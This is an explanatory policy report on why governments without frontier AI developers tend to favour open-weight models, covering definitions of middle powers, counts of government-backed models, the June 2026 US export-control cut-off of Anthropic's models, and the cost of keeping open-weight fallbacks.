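# Why middle-power governments tend to favour open-weight AI models

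## What open-weight models are and which countries count as middle powers

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Other countries have to rent access from those companies, build on models that somebody has published, or pay for models of their own. Governments in this position, which policy writers now call "middle powers", tend to favour open weights. People use both "open-weight" and "middle power" loosely, and "favouring open weights" covers several policies that do not always go together.

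### What someone with the weights can do

A language model is a large network of simple computing units, and a weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection between them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's output, so they come to hold what the model has learned. The program needed to run them is short by comparison, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power effectively has the model.

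A customer of a closed model never receives a copy of the weights. The customer sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, lists the controls this arrangement leaves with the developer, including monitoring use, cutting off a customer, changing the safeguards and shutting the model down. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy.

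Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it on their own machines, offline if need be, so that medical or tax records never leave the building. They can also inspect the model's parameters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that some research into why a model produces a given output needs this direct access. Holders of a copy can retrain it too. Some closed developers sell retraining, but the adjusted weights normally stay on the supplier's servers, so the customer loses the benefit of that work when the contract ends. Holders of an open-weight model can keep using their copy even if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its terms or obeys an order to stop serving foreigners.

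How much of this a government can use depends on its hardware and expertise. The largest open-weight models need a lot of both to run, and even more to retrain. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models themselves, cites an earlier argument that even the most open releases fail to democratise research, because the work still takes a data centre. The weights also don't show what text the developer trained the model on, so nobody can rebuild the model from them or check the training data for gaps. A downloaded model doesn't update automatically. Its holder has no right to the developer's next model and must install every fix, whereas the host of a closed model can fix it for all customers at once.

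The same property is much less attractive to developers, because a company can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, can delete a file, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, treats such deletion as a real obstacle for casual misusers. Deletion does not stop a determined person from finding a copy stored or posted elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025.

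The developer also cannot see what happens to those copies, so it cannot spot patterns of abuse or trace a harmful use back to a user. Closed developers also have a narrow view of what customers do with a model, as Tse and colleagues concede. Retraining can remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and sometimes it weakens them by accident, when a well-meaning user trains on harmless data. Researchers are working on models that resist such tampering, with limited success so far. Because the developer cannot withdraw copies, a criminal group can keep using a model after a foreign supplier changes its mind, just as a health ministry can.

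### From closed service to open source

Politicians often say "open source" when they mean that a model can be downloaded. In the stricter sense, a model is open source if its developer releases the weights, the code and sufficient information about the training data under a free licence. Few models meet that standard, and specialists still argue about how much a developer must disclose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access, starting with models that no outsider can use. Four categories are enough to classify most of the models that governments discuss.

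| Position | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Send requests to the developer's servers, on the developer's terms | Anthropic's Claude models |
| Open weights, restricted licence | Download, run and retrain the model within limits that the developer sets | Meta's Llama models |
| Open weights, permissive licence | Download, run and retrain the model with few legal limits, but without the training data | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b |
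| Open source | All of this, and also study or repeat the training itself | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI |

The rows combine how much the developer publishes with what the licence permits, though these can vary separately. BigScience, a research collaboration, released its model BLOOM with the weights, data and code, but the licence forbids certain uses. BLOOM is therefore more transparent than gpt-oss-120b but has a more restrictive licence.

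In practice, a developer has little power to enforce a licence once someone has downloaded the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence terms prohibited it. Meta could object, but it could not cut off their access. This weak enforcement is somewhat reassuring for a government worried about losing access. But a ministry or national company that wants to stay within the law still has to comply with the licence, and a restrictive one can block a commercial product even when the model files are on its own servers.

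The best open-weight models also lag behind the best closed ones, by six months to a year according to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites this estimate as a reason for urgency about open releases. A government that relies on open-weight models usually accepts capabilities roughly equal to those of the best models a year earlier.

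### How developers train and adapt a model

Pretraining comes first and costs the most. The developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Continued pretraining trains a base model further on a large body of new text, for example in one language. Fine-tuning is shorter and adjusts a model to a task, a style or a set of instructions, often with sample answers or rewards for good output. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, and its cost recurs with every use. That cost has grown as newer models work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anyone who starts from downloaded weights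 doesn't have to pay for the pretraining, because somebody else already has.

### What "middle power" means

Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat, used the term "middle power" for states between the great and the small. Canadian and Australian diplomats revived it in the 1940s when they wanted a recognised role in the new United Nations. Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, finds no agreed definition, threshold or list. He suggests the category could in principle include most G20 members other than the United States and China, though India, Brazil, France and the United Kingdom may see themselves as more than middle powers.

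*Is anyone a middle power?* (Robertson and Carr, 2023) sorts scholars' definitions of middle powers into four groups, based on a country's function in international institutions, its rank in material strength, its behaviour, or what it calls itself. The paper shows that scholars never applied rank consistently, though it seems the objective choice. Canada and Australia, the classic cases, usually come between eighth and fifteenth in lists of economic or military size, well above the middle of 195 states. Russia and Brazil rank close to them but are almost never called middle powers. According to the paper, a country's support for the order that the United States led after 1945 decided whether it counted as a middle power.

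Robertson and Carr examine six states that call themselves middle powers and conclude that scholars should retire the concept. Richard Higgott, who helped propose the behavioural definition in 1993, now writes that the picture of middle powers as "good international citizens" was always overstated and is out of date (Higgott 2026).

Writers on AI policy have kept the term but dropped most of these associations. Anton Leicht, in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, defines the group as "most advanced economies that are not the US or China" and names Germany, France, India, Japan and South Korea. The wording is slightly ambiguous, since it could mean the majority of advanced economies or the most advanced ones, and India fits poorly on either reading. A later definition in Leicht and Ball's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) fits better. It describes countries with strong institutions and industry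 but no ability to develop frontier AI. The research institute Chatham House, in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), adds ambition to the definition, describing middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence AI's development, use and governance.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has influence as a market, a regional rule-maker or a participant in international negotiations. The definition drops wealth as a criterion because a test of economic advancement would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI developers in the sample. All twenty jurisdictions have to govern models built elsewhere by companies they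 can neither license nor tax.

This definition by position suits the question of open weights best, because governments fear losing access and depending on one supplier when they have no frontier developer at home, whatever their wealth or conduct at the United Nations. Japan and Kenya have very different means of responding, but neither can order a domestic company to keep supplying it with a frontier model.

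Schwab and colleagues count a jurisdiction as a middle power if no developer headquartered there had trained a model using more than 10^26 computational operations by 30 July 2026. They take this threshold from California's Senate Bill 53, which uses it as part of its definition of a frontier model.

France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates of computation put both countries below the threshold. One larger training run could move either country above it. That might not change much, because a French ministry that wanted the best available model would probably still have to buy it from an American company. Unlike most other middle powers, France and Canada each have a national developer to promote, which bears on their policies.

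The United Kingdom is one of the twenty, and Chatham House also treats it as a middle power. Its inclusion depends on how "headquarters" is interpreted, because Google DeepMind, a leading frontier laboratory, has its head office in London but belongs to an American company. That ownership is a good reason to keep classing the United Kingdom as a middle power, though its government has closer access to a frontier laboratory than Japan's does.

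The European Union is not a state, but it makes binding rules for one of the world's largest markets, and Schwab and colleagues count it as a jurisdiction alongside its members France and Germany. These three overlap in any count of countries, because France and Germany help to write EU law. An EU law that favours open models is therefore not independent evidence of what the French and German governments want.

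The sample includes the United Arab Emirates but not Saudi Arabia. The researchers chose their cases partly for regional spread and the languages they could read, so Saudi Arabia's absence is weak evidence about whether it is a middle power. It hosts no frontier developer, but it has money and a plan to become an AI superpower by 2030. Chatham House counts the Gulf states among the middle powers, with cheap energy as their main bargaining chip.

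### What "favouring open weights" can mean

A government can release its own models by paying a university, a public laboratory or a company to train them and publish the weights. Apertus, developed by Switzerland's public research institutions, is an example. This is the most visible form of support and the easiest to count.

A middle-power government can also build on models that others have published. A national laboratory might take a base model from Meta or the Chinese company Alibaba, train it further on local text and use the result in schools or tax offices. The government benefits from open models even if it doesn't publish its adapted version.

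A country can exempt open models from rules by law, even if it has no national model. Its legislature may excuse publishers of open-weight models from duties that apply to closed developers, such as reporting to a regulator. It may also reject release restrictions, which are rules that forbid, delay or set conditions on publishing weights. Foreign companies benefit from these choices at least as much as domestic ones.

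Finally, a government can argue for openness abroad, in summit declarations and treaty negotiations. The declaration from the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris endorsed open-source AI for the public. It had 64 signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Özcan and colleagues point out that the declaration did not distinguish advanced models from others.

A government can adopt one of these policies without the others. It may run its public services on Chinese weights for years without publishing any models of its own, or sign a declaration in Paris and then buy closed American models. The motives also differ. A shortage of good models in the national language is a reason to adapt somebody else's weights, but it hardly explains a campaign against release restrictions at a summit. The consequences for safety differ too. A government that publishes a model well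 below the frontier adds little to what anyone can already download, whereas an exemption for open weights without a capability limit also covers the next frontier model, whoever builds it.

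## How strong the pattern is

Publishing models is the easiest of these policies to count. The fullest count is the *Sovereign AI Index* from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Pablo Chavez, Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon released it in April 2026, with data up to January. The index lists 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty are large language models, and developers had published the weights of 37 of them (74 per cent). Chavez's headline figure is 86 per cent because it includes models that their backers have only promised to release.

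### How CNAS chose the projects

CNAS applied three tests to each project. The government had to support it with both a formal instrument, such as a law, contract or grant agreement, and something of value, such as money, land or computing time. The project had to treat domestic AI as a strategic asset for security, the economy or the national culture and language. The public contribution had to be more than trivial, meaning at least $250,000 for a model or dataset and $2 million for infrastructure. CNAS kept these floors low to avoid mistaking a country's poverty for a lack of ambition. Where a government disclosed no budget, the researchers judged the contribution from the scale of the work and evidence of how public money reached it.

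The resulting sample includes Uganda and Oman, which few people would call middle powers, and leaves out every government that has started nothing. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) write in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that many governments "have yet to make serious moves of any kind".

CNAS also left out contracts that mainly buy ready-made commercial access, such as API subscriptions, so a ministry that gives every civil servant a closed American chatbot doesn't appear in the data. A company's closed model is also excluded if the state has not backed it, and many companies now sell "sovereign" AI without state backing. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, found that most such products from smaller firms are built on foreign technology. The count therefore describes what governments do when they pay for a model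 of their own, and can't show that they prefer open models to closed ones in general.

The researchers' search method probably tilts the result further towards openness. They monitored Hugging Face for new releases and dropped any project with thin sourcing. Published models are easy to find and verify because their files and documentation are online, but a closed model inside a defence ministry could be both absent from Hugging Face and too thinly sourced to include. Nobody knows how many such models exist, so the true share of closed projects could be slightly or much higher than in the index.

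Some of the fifty projects also don't represent a decision by a single national government. CNAS gives one entry to OpenEuroLLM, a programme shared by European countries, and another to Aina, the language project of the Spanish region of Catalonia. A $250,000 adaptation counts as much as a national programme. Weighting the projects by money would not help much, because most of the money seems to go to other things. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the updated web edition of CNAS's index, reports that the ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 per cent of all disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two thirds. That total covers data centres as well as models, and one cloud project in Abu Dhabi has a budget of $3.54 billion.

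### Published, promised and closed models

Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, sorted the 50 language models by release status.

| Release status, January 2026 | Projects |
|---|---|
| Weights published under a permissive licence | 26 |
| Weights published with restrictions, such as non-commercial use only | 11 |
| Announced as open but not yet published | 6 |
| Closed | 3 |
| Unclear | 4 |

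Published and promised models together make up 43 of the 50, which gives the 86 per cent figure. Without the promised models, the share is 74 per cent. If all the promised and unclear models were eventually published, it would be 94 per cent. The range is wide, but even the lowest figure is a clear majority.

Counting only models under permissive licences lowers the share to 52 per cent, because it excludes 11 of the 37 published models. The G7's digital ministers recommended this stricter usage in May 2026, in a non-binding text called *G7 Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language*. They reserve "open weights" for models under an unrestricted licence and call the rest "weights available".

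The six promises deserve some caution because CNAS warns that announced projects may be delayed or never materialise. Models presented as closed can also become open. The Indian company Sarvam, which the government had chosen to build a national model, presented two models as closed at the Delhi summit in February 2026. It published both a few weeks later under Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence, according to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026). A count on the day of the summit would have listed both as closed.

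The three closed projects are Brazil's SoberanIA, Oman's Moein and a pilot by the Vietnamese company Viettel. Chavez classes SoberanIA as closed "at launch", so it may have opened since, as Sarvam did. Moein is for internal government use and the Viettel pilot is for public administration. A model that drafts replies for civil servants has few potential users outside government, and that may be the only reason its owners kept it private. These cases are therefore poor evidence that Oman or Vietnam opposes open models. However, they look like the kind of project that a search of public sources would tend to miss.

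CNAS's August update to the index, *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), has data up to June 2026 and lists 184 projects in 67 countries and the European Union, about 63 of which are model projects. It has no new figures on release status, so the January figures remain the best available on openness. A growing share of new projects is infrastructure, such as data centres, which can run open and closed models equally well. Infrastructure made up 80 per cent of the projects that governments started in the first half of 2026, up from 62 per cent in the previous six months.

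### Whether governments chose openness or inherited it

Forty of the 50 projects disclose how the developers built the model. They trained it from scratch in 17 of these projects, started from an existing open-weight model in 19, and did both in four.

Chavez reports that teams that adapt somebody else's model generally release the result under the original's licence, so a government that starts from Llama usually ends up with Meta's conditions. According to OpenUK, the Llama 2 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence, and it bars everyone from using the model's output to improve other language models. A government that starts from a model under Apache 2.0 can release its own model on much freer terms. The division between 26 permissive and 11 restricted projects may therefore mostly reflect which base model each team picked, and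 teams may have picked for reasons that had little to do with openness.

Neither Llama's licence nor Apache 2.0 obliges anyone to release an adapted version, so the governments behind these 23 projects could have kept theirs private. They gave up little by publishing, because anyone can already download the base model and the governments were sharing only what they had added.

Models trained from scratch are a better test, because their backers paid for everything and aren't bound by an earlier model's licence. Chavez finds the same tendency among these models, such as Italy's Minerva, Germany's SOOFI and India's BharatGen. By his totals, at least ten of the 17 projects trained purely from scratch are open or promised as open, even if all seven closed or unclear projects are among the 17, so inheritance from earlier models cannot explain the whole pattern.

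But middle powers give up little by being open here too. CNAS judges that all of these home-grown models are far behind the frontier. About two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. The Italian government gives up very little by publishing Minerva, while OpenAI would lose a large income if it published its best model. The index doesn't show what a middle power would do with a model that foreigners would pay to use.

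A few projects come closer to that situation, and they differ in how open they are. South Korea's A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, and its developers trained it from scratch for about 73 days on up to 1,536 advanced Nvidia chips. Anyone may download it under Apache 2.0 and use it commercially. The state paid part of the cost through grants, while SK Telecom, which led the project, bought the chips itself. The British government has announced an investment in a frontier model from a consortium called Lumen. OpenUK reports that a founder of Cosine, the company backing the consortium, has indicated that the model will not be open source. This does not quite rule out published weights, because people use "open source" loosely, but it suggests little enthusiasm for publishing them.

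More such tests are likely. CNAS counted 21 models trained from scratch in June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. (Its August commentary gives their share as about 40 per cent of model projects, although 21 out of roughly 63 is a third.)

### What ten governments have done

There is no count as careful as CNAS's for the other ways of favouring open weights. The table below combines official texts with CNAS's project entries and a survey by OpenUK. OpenUK is an advocacy group for open technology that partnered with Meta at the launch of Llama 2, so it may exaggerate both its praise for openness and its complaints about governments that neglect it. A dash means that there is no clear evidence either way, not that the government refused.

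| Government | Publishes models it funds | Adapts models from elsewhere | Spares open models from rules | Promotes openness abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Divided | Yes | No general AI law | Partly |
| France | – | – | Yes, through EU law | Yes |
| Japan | No clearly closed project | – | – | Yes, in the G7 |
| South Korea | Yes | Not in its main programme | – | – |
| India | Yes, after a delay | Yes | Voluntary guidelines | – |
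| Singapore | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Canada | – | – | – | Yes, in the G7 |
| Switzerland | Yes | – | – | – |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Brazil | Not at launch | – | – | – |

The evidence is strongest that these governments publish and adapt open-weight models, and several do both. Singapore's SEA-LION and the Emirati reasoning model K2-Think both build on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. In India, Sarvam built a 2025 model on the French Mistral Small, was criticised at home for depending on it, and then trained its later models from scratch. South Korea's main programme requires models to be built from scratch. Switzerland also built Apertus from scratch, and the canton of Ticino then adapted it to translate confidential documents.

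France gets a dash for publishing because its best-known open models come from Mistral, a private company, so the dash partly reflects how publishing is defined. A government that promotes a national company and gets credit for its open releases has less need to pay for a public model.

Regulation provides little evidence of the pattern. EU law, which applies in France, lightens some duties for open-source providers. Britain leaves AI to its existing sector regulators, and India relies on voluntary principles plus binding rules for a few specific harms. Neither country imposes general duties on AI developers, so neither has any from which to exempt open models. The lack of such duties benefits closed developers as much as publishers of open weights, so it is not much of a sign that either government favours open models.

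The evidence in the diplomacy column is weaker than it looks. The "yes" for Japan and Canada rests on the G7 text, which the ministers prepared in a three-month partnership with the Open Source Initiative (2026), an organisation that promotes open source. But the ministers also wrote that openness "should be assessed in light of" dual-use concerns, security vulnerabilities and supply-chain risks. France has done more, since it hosted the Paris summit and held the G7 presidency when the ministers adopted the text. Britain adopted the G7 text but did not sign the Paris declaration. Canada also praised open source in its June 2026 national strategy. The passage that OpenUK quotes cites outside evaluation, faster research and more competition as reasons.

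Stated policy may also overstate what ministries do. In OpenUK's report, Sachiko Muto, who chairs the advocacy group OpenForum Europe, describes a study of 16 digitally advanced countries that she and Johan Linåker did for the Danish government. They found that almost all of them had open-source policies, but the results were very uneven. Italy, France and the Netherlands have each told their officials to choose open source unless there is good reason not to, and according to Muto the officials usually find a reason. Her evidence concerns software in general, but it seems likely to apply to AI models too, because the same offices often buy both.

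### Lukewarm and divided governments

The United Kingdom is the clearest case of a divided government. In June 2026 it announced mentoring for open-source developers and a board that gives ten of them, all under 30, direct access to ministers. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the best AI tools "won't be built behind closed doors" (ITPro, *The UK is betting big on the power of open source AI*). An earlier fellowship brings AI experts into government to build tools that departments can run and change in house, including offline tools for defence teams. Meta gave the fellowship $1 million, according to the law firm CMS.

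These programmes are small, however. OpenUK complains that the government's main AI plan of 2025 left out open source, and calls its absence from the rest of British AI policy glaring. The larger investment, in Lumen, appears to be going to a closed model. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters that Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security. Other countries had become interested after Britain's AI Security Institute showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

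These positions are compatible if the government wants open tools for potholes and schools but closer control over the most capable models. No minister seems to have said that this is the aim. The policy may also change, because a new prime minister broke up the technology department in July and gave the AI minister a seat in the cabinet.

The United Arab Emirates backs both open and closed models. Chatham House notes that the government's open-weight model, K2-Think, came out in September 2025, a few months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a giant data centre that the country is building with OpenAI and Nvidia. K2-Think builds on a Chinese model, while OpenAI is the best-known closed developer in America. Judged by its releases, the country looks like a firm supporter of openness, but its larger spending suggests that it wants access to both kinds of model.

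India was slower to open its models than its later record suggests, and the one Brazilian model among the exceptions is closed. Japan is hard to classify. It is one of the two largest spenders and is training models from scratch, but its signature on a G7 text is weak evidence that it has a policy on releasing models.

### Whether the pattern is specific to middle powers

If favouring open-weight models means praising them, middle powers are not unusual, because the US and Chinese governments praise openness too. Digital Policy Alert's *G7 digital and technology ministers adopted vision document on AI openness* (2026) records that the United States adopted the same G7 text as Japan and Canada. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping made open source one of four pillars of China's AI policy, and he presented Chinese open models as a public good for developing countries.

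In practice, both leading countries, China and the United States, have reservations about open-weight models. Alibaba offers its newest Qwen generation only through its own cloud service, and China's latest five-year plan puts more emphasis on earning money from models. In Washington, OpenUK heard rumours in July of an order against Chinese open models, or of informal pressure on American companies to stop using them. A month later, the White House listed 15 technologies critical to national security, and open-weight AI was not among them (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

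The real difference seems to be in the countries' positions. American and Chinese companies supply the models that others adapt, so a decision by either government to restrict releases changes what the rest of the world can download. American officials considering open weights have to ask what China would gain from them, while Danish or Chilean officials have no lead to protect and mostly stand to gain from other people's releases. Of the 40 projects in the index that disclose their approach, 23 start at least partly from somebody else's weights.

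It is harder to tell whether middle powers publish more of what they fund, because CNAS left out the United States and China, so there is no comparison group. Publicly funded researchers in many countries routinely publish their results, so state funding might explain the high release rate better than middle-power status does. If so, publicly funded American models would be just as open. CNAS says it may add the two countries in a later version of the index, which would allow a direct test.

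## Open weights as insurance against losing access to American models

A country that hosts no frontier developer can lose access to the best models because of a decision in Washington. This happened in June 2026, and it strengthened an older argument for open weights, which is that no foreign government can switch off a model that a ministry already holds on its own computers. Such a model only works as insurance if somebody keeps it ready to run, which costs money every year. It will also usually be weaker than the model it replaces.

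### The cut-off of June 2026

Access to the strongest American models was narrowing before then. In April, Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos, to about fifty organisations because the model was good at finding security flaws in software. ORF Middle East, the regional arm of an Indian think tank, reports that the White House blocked a plan to raise the number to 120. Germany's central bank publicly asked for European access. In May, a Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and did not assume it would "always have early access to every frontier model".

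Anthropic then announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get Mythos after all. Less than two weeks later, as Winter-Levy and colleagues recount, the US government told the company to cut off every foreign user. The order came on 12 June in an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department, a notice to one company that a particular product now needs an export licence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence to provide Mythos, or the more limited public version called Fable, to any foreign person anywhere, including those working legally in the United States. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

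Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic as the supplier. Some companies' automated tasks stopped halfway through. Their contracts usually gave them no remedy, because Anthropic was obeying the law.

The government published no criteria for its decision. Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a possible way to get round Fable's safeguards, according to Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026). On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. On 1 July, 19 days after the first letter, Fable became available abroad again with tighter safeguards.

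OpenAI also limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6. Winter-Levy and colleagues are inconsistent about how much choice the company had, writing in one place that the administration "appeared to strong-arm" OpenAI and in another that it barred the public release. The administration later lifted this restriction too.

The cut-off was fairly narrow in practice. The letter covered two models from one company, so customers could still use Anthropic's older models or those of its American rivals. It was a bigger step legally. According to the lawyers whom Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the United States had never enforced export controls against the use of a running model, only against shipments of chips or transfers of weights. Using American software remotely from abroad had not generally counted as an export.

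### The 2025 diffusion rule

The Biden administration had already tried to decide which countries could have the best American models. In January 2025, in its last days, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. It defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that Schwab and colleagues use to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, and countries under an arms embargo faced a near-total ban. All other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import, and the American allies among them complained.

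The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main duties took effect, and did not replace it. But the export control laws behind the rule stayed in force, and the Commerce Department used them for the June 2026 letter. The 2025 rule had ranked friendly countries, and its controls on weights applied only to closed models.

### How governments responded

Emmanuel Macron publicly warned that European governments could not build on models that another country might switch off overnight, Woodward and Rogoyski report, citing the Peterson Institute for International Economics. The G7's leaders met at Évian in France a few days after the letter. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI 'kill switch' become reality at G7* (2026) describes unsettled allies and another boost for Europe's campaign for technological sovereignty. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme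 as a way around the block, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). The exemptions of 26 June were based on much the same idea, though this doesn't prove the talks produced them.

The allies first asked to have the American models back, which makes sense if they regard open weights as a second-best option for emergencies. Some governments had already started to prepare a backup. Woodward and Rogoyski class Japan's policy as "selective fallback", with domestic models and computers for particular purposes. The United States hedges similarly. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, a week before the letter to Anthropic, directs American security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

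The June letter cannot have caused the pattern that CNAS measured, because 37 government-backed models were already public in January. Fear of a cut-off could still have contributed, since governments sometimes insure against one long before it happens. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the case to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe responded by paying for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia and China did the same with GLONASS and BeiDou, and the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars in total. The comparison is imperfect, because Galileo is a full replacement for GPS, whereas an open-weight model is a cheaper and weaker substitute for the best closed one.

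### What a fallback is worth

A fallback is a model, and the computers to run it, that a government keeps ready in case access to a better foreign model ends. Let p be the chance of a cut-off in a given year, d its length in years, V the yearly value of the AI use at risk, and f the share of that value that the fallback preserves. The fallback pays for itself on average when

p × d × f × V > K,

where K is the yearly cost of keeping it ready.

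For example, if p is 0.2 (one cut-off every five years on average), d is 19/365 (the length of Fable's absence), f is 0.7 and V is $10 billion, the expected saving is about $73 million a year. The values of p, f and V are made up. Nobody has measured p, and a single episode is far too little evidence to estimate it.

The next table keeps p and V fixed and shows the expected yearly saving for other values of f and d.

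| Length of cut-off | f = 0.3 | f = 0.7 | f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $12 million | $27 million | $35 million |
| 19 days | $31 million | $73 million | $94 million |
| 90 days | $148 million | $345 million | $444 million |
| One year | $600 million | $1,400 million | $1,800 million |

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic computers for running open-weight or licensed models would cost "tens to low hundreds" of millions of dollars. This seems to be a total rather than a yearly cost, since they label yearly costs elsewhere. If a system costs $100 million, lasts four years and needs another $20 million a year for power and staff, K is $45 million, and the fallback breaks even with a 19-day cut-off about once every eight years. For a $300 million system with the same lifespan and running costs, K is $95 million, more than the $73 million in the example.

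However, the $10 billion figure is too high. Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate is for a system that serves government work and critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, and it could not serve a whole economy. If those users account for a tenth of the country's AI use by value, the expected saving falls to about $7 million a year. Other American models also stayed on sale after the June cut-off, so the loss was only the difference in value between Fable and the next best closed model. The risk of another such cut-off is therefore a weak reason to spend $45 million a year.

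Longer and broader cut-offs are a much better reason to insure. At f = 0.7 and V = $10 billion, a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing all American models for a year carries an expected loss of $140 million a year, almost twice that of a 20 per cent chance of losing them for 19 days. Such a cut-off would probably come during a serious dispute with Washington, when a government might need AI most. Governments also tend to pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as households do when they insure against fire. If the computers process tax or medical records every day in the meantime, only their spare capacity counts as the cost of insurance.

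The value of f depends heavily on the task. ORF Middle East argues that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), finds that countries can get "strategically sufficient" AI without building frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that sorting security alerts or reviewing code mostly doesn't need the best model either. But in a contest, the side with a slightly worse model can lose outright. An f of 0.7 could mean that the fallback preserves 90 per cent of the value in three quarters of the work and only 10 per cent in the rest, which might include defence against a foreign state's hackers.

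### What a working fallback needs

Storing the weights is cheap. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the files locally, because a government can close a download site or a hosting service as easily as it can close an API. Many users of open-weight models have no copy of their own and rent access from a specialised hosting company. If that company is American, an order from the US government could cut off their access too.

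Chips cost far more. Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on groups of 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips), and a government with many users would need several such groups. Most of these chips are American designs, so a government using this fallback would still rely on American suppliers for spare parts and upgrades. But the chips it already has will keep working during a cut-off, at least for a while.

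The computers also need reliable power, though much less than a training centre. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training frontier models draws 130 to 180. Staff have to install the model, test it on local tasks, adapt it and fix it when it breaks. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that evaluating such systems and training people to run them costs tens of millions of dollars a year, which could easily exceed the $20 million in the example above.

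Finally, the switch has to work. Software built around one model often behaves differently with another, because its instructions, connections to other programs and safety settings suit the original. If a ministry needs five days to switch during a 19-day cut-off, the expected saving in the example falls from $73 million to $54 million. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular practice switches for security-critical work, two independent suppliers and an open-weight fallback at home.

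A stored model also goes out of date. A government that downloaded the best open-weight model in early 2025 and never replaced it would have a poor fallback today. To keep f high, it needs somebody to keep publishing better models, so it has a reason to oppose release restrictions anywhere in the world. Insurance explains less well why governments publish their own models. Minerva would protect Italy just as well if the weights were secret, unless Italy wanted its allies to share the fallback.

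### How far behind the fallback is

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 after its release in April 2026. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to ORF Middle East. This is within Epoch AI's estimate of six months to a year. Woodward and Rogoyski think Kimi K3 narrowed the general gap in July, although the gap remained wide on cyber tasks.

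How much an eight-month lag matters depends on how much models improve in that time. Winter-Levy and colleagues therefore consider the speed of frontier progress and what they call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap alternatives. Each can be high or low, which gives four scenarios.

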